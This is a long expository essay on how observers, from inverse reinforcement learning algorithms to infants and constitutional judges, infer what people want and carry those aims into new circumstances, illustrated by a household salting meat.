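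Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested both approaches on four simulated grids. They trained learners where reaching the goal was worth 1, then moved them to versions where it was worth between 2 and 15 and movements were less reliable. The penalties led to unsafe behaviour in the new versions, while the inferred bans kept the learners safe. They also prove that a strict ban keeps a learner away from anything forbidden in both environments. However, bans take more data to learn. The paper's upper limit on the number of samples is larger for bans by a factor that depends on the discount factor and is about 100 when the discount factor is 0.9.

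Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth defend the use of penalties in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that searching for a penalty is equivalent to searching for a limit if the penalty can be as large as necessary. The penalty search is also simpler to compute. On most measures across five simulated robot tasks, their improved version of ordinary IRL earned more reward and broke the limits less often than a standard constraint method. They caution that the two methods used different learning algorithms, so IRL may not always be better.

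Hugessen and colleagues also argue that nothing is lost in a new environment, because a learner can turn the penalty back into a limit by adjusting the penalty's size to the new task. In their survey, Liu and colleagues doubt that this is any easier than inferring a limit directly. Yue and colleagues' learners failed because they kept the penalty at its old size, so their results do not contradict Hugessen and colleagues. In the household example, at an income of 24, a learner that keeps the penalty at 5/9 per unit buys 3.3 units of meat, which breaks the ration of 3. A learner that remembers the limit and raises the penalty until purchases respect it buys exactly 3.

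For the household that hates the smell of meat, though, 3.3 is the right answer, so it would be a mistake to infer a ban. The learner can't tell which approach is better until it knows which kind of household it is dealing with. Assuming a ban is reasonable when a mistake could kill someone, since a ban that is too strict usually loses only some reward. But that argument is much weaker when the choice is what a household eats for dinner.

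### Limits people would keep

A learner that has correctly identified a limit must still decide whether to obey it in the new circumstances. Scobee and Sastry describe a car that never exceeds 100 kilometres per hour because of the speed limit, and never accelerates by more than 4 metres per second each second because its engine is too weak. Their method represents both limits the same way, as combinations of situation and action that never occur. But if a stronger engine is fitted, the learner should drop the limit on acceleration and keep the one on speed.

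Even when a limit is known to be a rule rather than a shortage, people may or may not want to keep to it once circumstances change. Suppose meat becomes plentiful and the government ends rationing. A household that resented the ration will want 8 units of meat again. So may a household that supported the ration because it gave the neighbours a fair share, since the neighbours can now buy their own. A household whose religion allows only 3 units a week will still want 3. A learner will break the religious household's rule if it drops every old limit, and will go on rationing the other two households if it keeps them all.

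The tests that distinguished a limit from a distaste do not distinguish these three households. All three would buy exactly 3 units of meat at a high income and spend twice as much on meat as on bread at a low one. At an income of 12, each has a shadow price of 5/9, because the shadow price measures how much meat they are giving up, not whether they think they should give it up.

Other evidence might help, such as whether people campaigned for the rule or kept to it when nobody could check. Anwar and colleagues describe this sort of rule in drivers who take care not to endanger passers-by, although no designer wrote that into the drivers' goals. But a household's weekly purchases would be the same whether it avoided the black market because it approved of the ration, feared a fine, did not know a seller or had lost its taste for meat after years of going without.

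## What happens when the learner is wrong about the circumstances or about how people chose?

To learn anything about *u* and *t* from the kitchen of 1850, an observer had to know how long salted meat and plain meat kept, and that the household usually chose the better option. Real observers have to estimate or guess both. Some mistakes hardly matter, but others can make a household that likes meat look like one that hates it.

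### A limit on the loss

Viano and colleagues studied a learner that believes the demonstrations come from its own environment when they really come from a slightly different one. The learner looks for a policy that takes it to each state as often as the demonstrator got there. Compared with a learner whose demonstrations did come from its own environment, it loses at most

γ × *R* × *d* / (1 − γ)²

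Here γ is the discount factor, *R* is the size of the largest reward, and *d* is the distance between the two sets of transition dynamics. This distance is the sum of the differences in the probability of each next state, for the action whose results differ most between the environments. For example, if a road always leads to town in one environment but leads to a swamp 5% of the time in the other, *d* is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1.

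With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and a distance of 0.1, the limit is 9. The maximum total reward is 10, so the theorem allows a difference of five percentage points to make the learner lose nearly all of it.

Viano and colleagues call the limit tight, but the loss in their example is only 0.9. A demonstrator takes a road that leads to a good place 95% of the time and to a bad place 5% of the time. The good place is worth 1 in every later period and the bad place −1. In the learner's environment, the same road always leads to the good place, and a second road always leads to the bad one. The learner mistakes the demonstrator's bad luck for a choice, so it takes the second road 5% of the time to end up in the bad place as often as the demonstrator did.

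The same thing could happen in the kitchen. In 1850, the household salted nearly all its meat, but about 12% still spoiled. If a learner with a refrigerator tried to match this figure, it would have to leave some meat out until it went bad.

### Training against an opponent

To avoid this, Viano and colleagues train the learner against an opponent that, at each step, takes control with a fixed probability and makes the worst available move. The learner must still match the demonstrator's visits to each state, but the opponent's moves account for some of those visits. In the example with two roads, an opponent that takes control 5% of the time accounts for every visit to the bad place, so the learner can always choose the good road and its loss falls to zero.

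Tests of the robust method used five simulated grids, where each move had some probability of sending the agent to a random square. This probability ranged from 0 to 20% for the demonstrator and from 0 to 10% for the learner. As the demonstrator's moves became less reliable, the ordinary method did worse, while the robust method still performed nearly as well as an agent that knew the true reward. When the demonstrator's moves were reliable, the robust method offered little benefit and sometimes did slightly worse than the ordinary one because it was too cautious. The robust method also did better than an ordinary method in a test with continuous movement.

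The main graphs show results for the opponent strength that worked best among several, which a learner could not have picked without knowing the true reward. When the opponent was too weak, the learner lost about as much as before, and when it was too strong, the learner became somewhat too cautious. Viano and colleagues suggest setting the opponent's probability of taking control to half the estimated distance between the environments, so the learner needs at least a rough idea of the demonstrator's circumstances.

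The method also works better for small differences than for large ones. If a refrigerator raises the chance that plain meat keeps from 10% to 95%, the distance is 1.7, and the opponent would have to be in control 85% of the time. Even for small differences, the general guarantee is weaker than the one for the ordinary method. With the numbers used above and an opponent in control 5% of the time, the guarantee only limits the loss to 19, although the largest possible loss is 10.

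### Estimating circumstances and wants together

A learner could instead try to work out the demonstrator's circumstances from the record. This is difficult because people mostly do what works, so the record contains few examples of anything else. If a household salted 98 out of 100 joints of meat, the learner can estimate quite well how often salted meat keeps, but has only two joints from which to estimate how often unsalted meat does.

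Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* that the choices contain information about the missing outcomes. If travellers keep going the long way round a forest, the forest is probably hard to cross, even if no recorded traveller tried to cross it. They search for the combination of reward function and transition dynamics that makes the recorded choices and outcomes most likely.

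The researchers tested the new method on a map made from a satellite image. A simulated traveller moved in the intended direction 80% of the time on open ground but only 30% in the forest. The new method needed far fewer demonstrations than two existing ones to predict the traveller's behaviour well. It also did better when the researchers transferred the estimated rewards and dynamics to a second map.

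But travellers might also avoid a forest because they dislike it. The test made these explanations easier to separate because the reward depended only on each square's brightness and whether it was the goal, and all forest squares followed the same rules of movement. An observer of the kitchen who did not know how well plain meat kept would have a harder time, because the household might avoid leaving meat plain either because it spoiled quickly or because they liked salt.

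### Mistaken beliefs

An observer who knows the circumstances exactly can still misjudge what a demonstrator wanted if the demonstrator did not know those circumstances. Suppose a household values edible meat at *u* = 5 and believes that moonlight spoils meat. The household thinks closing the larder shutters at night raises the chance of edible meat from 0.4 to 0.9. The log-odds of closing them are then 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the household closes them on 92% of nights.

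A learner that knows moonlight is harmless, and assumes the household knows it too, cannot explain this as concern for the meat. It has to conclude that the household likes closed shutters for their own sake, half as much as it likes having edible meat. Once the household has a refrigerator, a learner acting on this reward will still close the shutters on 92% of nights, although the household no longer has any reason to.

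Herman and colleagues included the demonstrator's beliefs as a separate unknown in their equations, but assumed in their experiments that those beliefs were correct. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, dropped that assumption. They first watched someone perform tasks with known goals and found the beliefs that would make the person's actions sensible. They then used those beliefs to interpret the person's actions when the goal was unknown.

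The first step needs more than one task. Someone who believed that every action led straight to the goal might do anything, so this belief would explain any behaviour. Several tasks with different goals rule it out, because the same beliefs must explain the person's actions in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried requiring that the believed result of each action be one that some action could really produce. This helped when the beliefs were not too far from the truth.

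In a simulated grid, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) failed to learn the rewards of a demonstrator with false beliefs. A two-step method, which first estimated the beliefs and then used them in IRL, succeeded. Estimating rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. Reddy and colleagues say their algorithm could in principle work without known goals, but that this usually makes the right beliefs too hard to learn.

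In another experiment, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, and seemed to underestimate gravity. An observer who assumed that they understood the game's physics might have concluded that they wanted to crash. The players' estimated beliefs described a slower game than the real one. A computer used these beliefs to infer where each player was trying to go, then chose the controls that would take the craft there under the real physics. With this help, the players' rate of successful landings rose significantly. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

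This assistance worked, which is good evidence that the estimated beliefs were useful but weaker evidence that the players held them. Someone who understood the physics perfectly but reacted too slowly might also have played as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people know the true dynamics but plan with a simpler model because the full one is too demanding.

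The method also assumes that beliefs stay the same, which is reasonable for a player who has practised for a while but riskier for households over several decades. An observer of the kitchen would need some tasks in which the household's goal was known for certain.

### How much do small errors matter?

Learners can also be wrong about how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which of these errors are harmless. One is misjudging the size of the bonus for randomness. If the bonus in the salted-meat example was really 2 instead of 1, the true *u* and *t* are twice the observer's estimates, but the estimated ratio of *u* to *t* is still right, and so is the ranking of every possible policy.

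A learner that assumes the common exponential rule can tolerate larger errors if it only needs to know which policies are best in the old environment. It will identify them correctly as long as people choose every action sometimes and the best action most often. A learner that assumes people always choose the best action cannot tolerate such errors. Neither assumption protects a learner when people regularly favour a worse action over the best one.

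The same paper showed that a learner needs exactly the right transition dynamics and discount factor to be sure of getting the best policies exactly right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that small errors in these can do more than a little harm, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had presumed the year before.

The distance between two reward functions can be measured on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies the same way and 1 means they rank them in opposite ways. A distance of about 0.5 means the functions are almost unrelated, as nearly all pairs are. If the learner's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about the results of a single action in a single state.

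This happens for the same reason that the cow households were unpredictable. Rewards that cancel exactly under one discount factor or set of transition dynamics no longer cancel under a slightly different one. If those rewards are large enough, the remainder outweighs everything else the demonstrator cares about.

The proofs assume that the behavioural model ignores changes to the reward that cancel out in this way, as all the standard models do. An error in the discount factor matters only if at least one action affects what happens next. Most importantly, the proofs assume that the learner considers every possible reward function, including ones with enormous rewards that almost cancel.

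The salted-meat example does not meet this last condition, because the household cares only about edible meat and a salty taste. Suppose an observer of the household with *u* = 3.75 and *t* = 1 thinks that plain meat stayed edible 11% of the time in 1850, instead of 10%. From the household's salting before and after the refrigerator arrived, the observer will still get *t* right and will estimate *u* as 3.80. The error is small only because the observer assumed in advance what the household could have wanted.

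Viano and colleagues' limit shrinks to zero as the two environments become more alike. This doesn't contradict these results, because the limit covers how well a learner does in its own environment when it matches the demonstrator's visits to each state. It also depends on the size of the largest reward. Skalse and Abate instead ask whether the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly. A learner can do well in its own environment while its inferred reward is badly wrong, and the error may appear only when it uses that reward for something else.

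These are worst cases, and real errors may do less damage. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues that used several models of human behaviour from psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

### Wants or mistakes?

A learner cannot avoid these errors by working out from behaviour alone both what people want and how they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour is consistent with any wants if the learner may assume any model of how people choose.

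For example, the household with *u* = 3.75 and *t* = 1 chooses better options more often. Another household, with *u* = −3.75 and *t* = −1, hates both edible meat and salt, but it chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of *minus* its value, so it chooses what it dislikes more often. The two minus signs cancel, so both households salt their meat 98% of the time in 1850 and 73% of the time with a refrigerator, and they behave identically in any other circumstances. Observing more environments can reveal what people wanted when the behavioural model is known, but it can't distinguish these two households.

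A learner cannot use simplicity to decide whether to preserve the meat or let it rot, even though the second explanation seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the wants and the behavioural model. By this measure the two explanations are almost equally simple, since turning one into the other takes only two minus signs.

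They also describe three explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever they wanted.
- The person wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing, and always chooses perfectly.
- The person wants, at every moment, to avoid what they are doing, and always makes the worst choice.

All three fit any behaviour, and none is much more complicated than the simplest possible explanation of a person's behaviour. Given that explanation, one short program can work out what the person does in every situation, and a second can turn that list of actions into any of the three.

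Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that an explanation people would accept as reasonable is more complicated than these, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it operates. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and even change their own minds about it.

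This part of the argument is a conjecture. But even if it is false and the reasonable explanation is among the simplest, the exact opposite explanation is about as simple and fits the behaviour just as well.

The result also depends on the programming language, because someone could invent one in which the reasonable explanation is very short. But to do so on purpose, they would already need to know which explanation was reasonable. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem either.

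### What breaks the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as choosing well, that observation alone cannot supply. They think people must share some assumptions of this kind, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

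IRL methods already make assumptions of this kind. Under the exponential rule, people choose better options more often, which rules out the household that is drawn to what it dislikes. The theorem therefore shows that these methods avoid getting people's wants backwards because of an assumption that the data could never have confirmed.

Some researchers add particular biases to the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate describe work by Evans and colleagues on people who discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, which can lead them to abandon their own plans. If a household means to save half its meat for the winter but eats it all in the autumn, this model treats the feast as a lapse. Another observer might say that the household wanted the feast more. Both explanations can predict the same meals, but they differ on whether a learner should lock the larder.

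One could also try to explain apparent biases as sensible shortcuts for a brain with limited time and computing power, perhaps in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this might account for many biases in theory, but they object that it is extremely difficult in practice and assumes that people's goals roughly amount to reproductive success, which they do not.

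Labelled examples are a more practical way to break the tie. If the observer knows what someone wanted in a few tasks, the person's behaviour in those tasks shows how their wants lead to choices. The Lunar Lander study relied on such examples, because the researchers knew the players were trying to land between the flags. Shah and colleagues used a similar two-step approach to learn a behavioural model in 2019, but Skalse and Abate say that work ran into significant practical difficulties.

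Labels do rule out the perverse household if the observer knows of even one occasion when it was clearly trying to keep its meat edible. But the observer must trust the label and assume that the household chooses the same way on other occasions. People who misjudge gravity, and so play a video game badly, may still judge the risks of spoilt meat very well.

Another possibility is to look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is betting so confidently that he may have a better one. She calls his bet. She may want his money and believe that her hand is better, or she may be in love with him, believe from his manner that his hand is better, and want him to win. Her call is consistent with both explanations, even though what she wants in one is the opposite of what she wants in the other.

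If Alice were a computer program, an observer could settle the question by reading her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was *below* half. The observer would still have to establish that the variable labelled as her chance of winning represented that, because a programmer can give a variable any name. With a human Alice, the observer would have to find the corresponding quantity in her brain without any labels.

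## How do people carry an intention over to new circumstances?

People can often work out what someone was trying to do without inspecting their brain, and carry that intention over to a different situation. A cook with a refrigerator who finds an 1850 recipe for salted beef can usually guess which steps still matter. Since behaviour alone never determines what someone wanted, the cook must be adding assumptions. Psychologists have looked for such assumptions in infants, and courts need them whenever they apply an old text to a new invention.

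### Switching on a lamp with the head

In 1988 the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-old infants an adult who switched on a lamp by leaning forward and touching it with the forehead. A week later, two-thirds of the infants did the same, although using a hand would have been easier. György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király repeated the experiment in 2002. For some infants, the adult pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands, and only 21% of them copied the head action. Among infants who saw her with her hands free, 69% copied it.

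The researchers concluded that the infants had taken the constraint into account. An adult whose hands are full has to use her head instead, so this doesn't suggest that the head works better, but an adult with free hands has passed over an easier option and presumably has a reason.

In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely spell out the assumption behind this account, which is that people reach their goals by the most efficient action their situation allows. An observer who assumes this can infer any one of the goal, the action and the constraints from the other two. The assumption is a behavioural model, like the exponential rule in inverse reinforcement learning, but it is stricter because it does not allow for mistakes.

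But it does not fully explain what the infants did. Those who saw the adult with free hands also used their own hands, so they had already found the easy way to light the lamp when they tried the awkward one. Under the 2002 account, copying was a sign that infants were looking for the adult's reason, and not copying was a sign that they had found one. Király and colleagues, two of whom had proposed that account, now say this makes the account "un-falsifiable".

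Another proposal is that infants take an adult who looks at them and calls their name to be teaching them something. If she lights a lamp with her forehead and the situation doesn't explain why, they conclude that this is how one is supposed to use the lamp. In a new experiment, whether the adult's hands were free affected infants' copying when she addressed them, but had no significant effect when she came in and lit the lamp without looking at them. Infants who copied her rarely began with the forehead. More used the mouth first, as if they had learned "touch it with your head" and not a particular movement. Far fewer infants copied her when she stopped just short of the lamp and it stayed dark.

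Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, doubt that the infants were reasoning about the adult's situation. They point out that an adult wrapped in a blanket looks strange and may distract infants from what she does with her head. In Leipzig, they first reproduced the original result. Then they had the adult wrap herself up five minutes earlier and play ball with the infant by kicking, so that the infant could get used to how she looked. Her hands were still occupied, even more obviously than before, but 73% of these infants copied the head action.

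*Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) found no difference between the two conditions in Sweden, either in a laboratory or in familiar places such as the children's homes.

| Experiment | Copied when hands were free | Copied when hands were occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2002) | 9 of 13 | 3 of 14 |
| Leipzig (2012) | 10 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
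| Leipzig, infants used to the blanket | not tested | 11 of 15 |
| Adult addressed the infant (2013) | 11 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| Sweden (2017) | 12 of 26 | 17 of 37 |

The Swedish result is easier to reconcile with the others. The adult did not shiver or say that she was cold, so the infants may not have understood that she needed to hold the blanket. The result in the third row is harder to explain. The adult addressed the infants and plainly could not use her hands, so both the original account and the one based on teaching predict little copying. But that group had only 15 infants, so the result needs repeating.

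Markus Paulus and colleagues propose a third explanation, that infants copy more readily when the adult's posture matches their own. Infants put their hands on the table to steady themselves as they lean forward. In one test, infants often copied an adult who held a ball in each hand but rested her hands on the table. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) dispute the group's evidence in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*. Beisert and colleagues note that matching postures cannot explain why infants copied an adult whose hands were under a blanket.

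Dogs behave much like the infants in the original study. *Popperian Dogs* (Huber, 2026) describes an experiment in which a trained dog pulled a rod with her paw, although dogs prefer to use their mouths. Dogs that watched her copied the paw action if her mouth had been free, but used their own mouths if she had been carrying a ball in her mouth. Huber leaves open whether the observers need any idea of what the demonstrator was thinking. They may only need to take account of the action, its result and any constraint on the demonstrator.

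### When observers ignore the circumstances

Older children often copy steps that are visibly useless. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten had three- and four-year-olds watch an adult open a transparent puzzle box using some unnecessary actions, then gave them the box with a reward inside. The children repeated those actions, whereas chimpanzees left them out. Psychologists call this copying over-imitation, and *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that later studies confirmed it across cultures and in adults. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, the participants did not know they were in an experiment, and 84 of 100 children and adults copied at least some of the useless steps. Only 18 of 121 people who had seen no demonstration performed them.

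*Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* describes one explanation, that children believe the useless steps help produce the result. A driving network makes the same kind of error when it treats the brake light as a cause of braking. But this cannot be the whole explanation. Király and colleagues cite a study by Ben Kenward in which preschool children copied steps they had already discovered to be unnecessary, apparently because they took them to be rules. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014) also found that over-imitation increased between the ages of five and eight, when children presumably get better at telling which steps matter. The older children copied more when the demonstrator did not make eye contact, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people copy odd actions because someone seems to be teaching them.

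Copying everything can be sensible for someone who does not know what each step is for. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* reports a theory that this copying lets people quickly learn customs and rituals they would struggle to work out alone. A child in 1850 who salted meat because the family did would have kept it edible without knowing anything about spoilage.

Adults also make too little allowance for circumstances when they judge what other people believe. In 1967 Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked American students to read an essay for or against Fidel Castro and estimate the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (most hostile) to 70 (most favourable). The average estimates were about 60 for a favourable essay and 17 for a hostile one when readers believed the writer had chosen which side to take, and still about 44 and 23 when they believed the writer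 had been told which side to take.

Knowing about the constraint therefore only halved the difference. If every writer obeyed, supporters and opponents of Castro would have been equally likely to write a favourable essay, and reading one should not have changed anyone's estimate of the writer's attitude. Readers could reasonably have treated enthusiasm as some evidence of that attitude, since an unwilling writer might argue badly. But psychologists have found in many other settings that people attribute behaviour to a lasting attitude or trait even when the situation is enough to explain it, a tendency they call correspondence bias. An observer with this bias could know about the Lenten fast and still conclude that people who ate salt cod on Fridays liked it.

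### Translating a constitution

Judges who apply an old constitution face a similar problem, though they work from a text instead of a demonstration. The people who wrote it are dead, and they wrote for a world without telephones or refrigerated trains. Lawrence Lessig (1996), in *Reading the Constitution in Cyberspace*, compares the judge's task to translation. To thank someone, a translator says "danke" in Germany and "merci" in France, changing the word to keep the meaning. Lessig argues that a judge may likewise have to change how a text applies to preserve what it means.

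*Fidelity and Constraint* (Lessig, 1997) divides applying a legal text in new circumstances into two steps. The judge first works out what the text meant in its original context, then how to carry that meaning into the present one. The first step involves finding what the authors took for granted, which is difficult because they had no reason to write it down.

Lessig uses the example of slaughtered meat. The American Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. If someone had asked the Constitution's framers whether this power covered slaughtered meat, they would have said no, because meat spoiled before it could travel far and the trade was local. In the nineteenth century, cold-storage transport created a national market. A judge who repeated the framers' answer now would exempt a large interstate trade from a power over interstate trade. Their answer presupposed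 that meat could not travel far, so now that it can, a judge who wants to keep their purpose has to change the answer.

This example is easy because the purpose is written in the text and the changed fact is about spoilage. Similarly, an observer who already knows that a household salts its meat only to preserve it can infer that the household would stop after getting a refrigerator. In harder cases, the judge also has to infer the purpose.

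### Wiretaps

The Fourth Amendment, adopted in 1791, forbids unreasonable searches of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court ruled that it did not apply to federal agents who had tapped telephone lines without a warrant and without entering anyone's property. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for the majority, reasoned that the amendment was aimed at physical intrusion and that the wires were not part of the house "any more than are the highways along which they are stretched".

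Justice Louis Brandeis disagreed, and Lessig presents his argument as a model of translation. In 1791 the state could not effectively invade someone's privacy without trespassing, so a rule against trespass also protected privacy. By 1928 much of private life took place over the telephone, where the state could listen without trespassing. Applying the old rule in the old way would leave people with much less protection than the framers had given them.

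The searches of 1791 give us little basis for choosing between these readings. Whether the framers cared about trespass itself or about privacy, they would have forbidden an officer to break into a house and read the owner's letters. But an officer could also invade privacy without trespassing, by listening at a window from outside, and the amendment did not forbid that. This counts in Taft's favour. Similarly, if a household went on salting meat during a frost, that would count against the idea that it salted meat only to preserve it. Lessig reports Brandeis's answer that eavesdropping mattered little when there were no police forces, and that it was a public act and a much smaller intrusion than unlimited wiretapping. So the framers may have ignored it because it was unimportant rather than because they approved of it.

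Brandeis had to make two assumptions to get from the text to a rule about telephones: that the framers opposed trespass mainly to protect privacy, and that they would still have wanted that protection in 1928. Taft had to assume that the limits of the old rule were part of what the framers wanted, not just a result of the technology they knew.

The Court adopted Brandeis's view in *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case in which federal agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth. It held that the Fourth Amendment protects "people, not places", and later courts have asked whether someone had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lessig (2006), in *Code v2*, considers this a fairly easy translation, because the framers consciously chose to protect people from state intrusion, and this protection was a central concern of the movement that founded the republic.

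### How broadly to state the purpose

Even someone who accepts that the framers wanted privacy must decide what kind. Lessig imagines a computer program that the police send through the internet to search every hard disk for illegally copied software. It reports any copies it finds and otherwise deletes itself. This is the kind of search the framers feared, because it covers everybody without any grounds for suspicion. But unlike the searches they knew, it would not inconvenience innocent people, who would not even notice it.

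The framers' purpose could have been to spare innocent people the burden of a search, or to keep the state out of their private affairs altogether. A judge in 1791 did not have to choose between these purposes, because every search that intruded on private affairs was also a burden. The program separates the two, and nothing in the old searches shows which one the framers would have kept. Lessig predicted in 1996 that courts would allow the program, and ten years later used it as an example of a *latent ambiguity*, a question that becomes apparent only when circumstances change.

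Another example has already reached the Supreme Court. The Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against" them. In 1791, a defendant could not watch a witness testify without the witness being able to see the defendant. Video later made this possible. In *Maryland v. Craig* (1990), the Court decided that one-way confrontation could be enough when there were strong reasons for it. Lessig likes the result but does not believe that it came from the framers, who never had to choose between one-way and two-way confrontation and might well have disagreed with one another.

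Lawyers call this the problem of the *level of generality*. An interpreter can state the purpose of the Fourth Amendment narrowly, as preventing officers from entering property without good cause, or more broadly, as protecting privacy, or more broadly still, as limiting the state's power over citizens. All of these fit the text and the cases its authors had in mind, but they lead to different answers about new technology. The objection to translation is that the interpreter chooses the level, and therefore the answer, but attributes that answer to the framers.

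Lessig reports that the historian and law professor Michael Klarman similarly complained that any line between the changes a translator should allow for and those to ignore will be "arbitrary". Lessig replies that a line is not arbitrary if there are good reasons for it. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks judges never have reasons, but it doesn't show that the reasons come from the framers. In *Olmstead*, some did, because there was historical evidence that the framers cared about privacy. For the search program, the judge would have to supply the reasons.

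The same uncertainty affects protections that nobody wrote into law. Lessig observes that in 1791 both the law and the difficulty of spying kept the state out of people's homes. Some people could hide their papers too well for any officer to find them. A rule requiring every encryption system to have a key that officials could use with a warrant would take that ability away. Lessig argues that people had it only because searching was hard, and that "friction doesn't convert to a right". This is consistent with Brandeis's view if the framers valued the warrant requirement. If they valued the amount of privacy people actually had, a faithful translation would have to replace the lost friction with a new legal right. The record shows that they had both the warrant requirement and that privacy, but not whether they would have wanted to keep each.

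### Limits on the translator

A judge may also believe that a translation is correct and still not adopt it. Harvard Law School's summary of *Fidelity & Constraint*, the 2019 book in which Lessig developed the theory, describes a second duty, "fidelity to role", which requires judges to act in ways that people at the time accept as proper for a judge. Lessig finds that American judges have usually followed this duty when it conflicts with fidelity to meaning. For instance, a translation may require so many contestable choices that the court appears to be making policy, so the judges leave the matter to the legislature.

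Thapar and Masterman, in a review of the book, agree that judges have both duties but deny that they conflict. They think a judge's role can help settle the meaning of an unclear text but should never override a clear meaning. The disagreement matters for inferring purposes from past rulings because, if Lessig is right, some rulings reflect what judges thought they were allowed to do rather than what they thought the text meant.

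The law professor John McGinnis objected that Lessig's account of these constraints lets politics back into translation. From the late 1930s, the Supreme Court largely stopped enforcing limits on federal power over the economy but protected individual rights more strictly. Lessig's earlier work explained both changes partly by the legal culture of the time, which affected what judges could do without seeming political. McGinnis replied that legal culture, unlike a fall in the cost of information, is not an independent fact, because it consists partly of the period's political ideas. A translator who adjusts for it may therefore fit the Constitution to the politics of the day.

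Even if judges can identify the right purpose and are free to follow it, translation has a further difficulty. It updates the facts and holds the original purpose fixed, but the new facts might have changed the purpose too. The framers valued privacy in a country with almost no police and no criminal gangs that worked by telephone. If they had known about large police forces and such gangs, they might have wanted more privacy than Brandeis did, or less. A judge who holds the framers' purpose fixed assumes that they would have kept it. Whether their purposes should still have authority today is a separate question.

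Some changes are hard to classify as changes in facts or changes in purposes. The Constitution says of the president that "he shall hold his Office during the Term of four Years". Lessig (2010), in *Translating and Transforming the Future*, points out that everyone now reads "he" as "he or she", though the framers would have found a woman president unthinkable. Lessig writes that if someone had asked Alexander Hamilton why there were no women in George Washington's cabinet, Hamilton would not have understood the question, and so would not have been embarrassed by it.

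Lessig counts the framers' view of women, like their beliefs about technology, among the things they took for granted. But people learned that meat could travel when refrigerated transport was invented, whereas their view of women in office changed mostly because their ideas of what was right changed, not because of a comparable discovery. A translator can still read "he" as "he or she" by treating the exclusion of women as a background assumption that later generations corrected, perhaps with the help of later amendments. If the exclusion was instead part of what the framers wanted, a translator would have to keep it, especially one who follows Lessig's advice to be humble and carry over a text's flaws along with its virtues.

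## Do people's wants stay the same when their circumstances change?

Judges who translate an old text hold its purpose fixed. Methods that infer a reward by comparing behaviour in several circumstances also hold wants fixed. An observer could work out that *u* = 3.75 and *t* = 1 from a household's salting before and after it got a refrigerator, but only if *u* and *t* stayed the same.

For the household that gradually came to like salt, *t* rose from 0 to 4 while *u* stayed at 5, and it salted 98% of its meat both at first and with a refrigerator. An observer who compares the first year with the refrigerator years will calculate *t* = 4 and *u* = 0, and conclude that the household never cared whether its meat spoiled. In fact, preventing spoilage was originally its only reason for salting. An observer who instead uses the last year before the refrigerator, when the household salted 99.97%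 of its meat, will calculate *u* = 5 and *t* = 4. Both values are correct for that year, but the household acquired the taste measured by *t* because it had no refrigerator.

### Explaining behaviour without tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists should never explain behaviour by a change of taste. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. If people behave differently, they argued, economists should keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes. They thought this principle even ruled out treating impatience as a taste.

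Their prices include more than what shops charge. The more good music people hear, the more they tend to want, which looks like a change of taste. Stigler and Becker suggest that what people want is musical *appreciation*, which they produce from listening time and skill, and that listening builds the skill. Suppose an hour of listening costs someone 12 in lost wages. A beginner who gets 2 units of appreciation from it pays 6 per unit, while an experienced listener who gets 6 units pays only 2. The experienced listener therefore consumes more appreciation, although both have the same utility function. (The beginner's true cost is somewhat below 6, because listening now also makes later listening more rewarding.)

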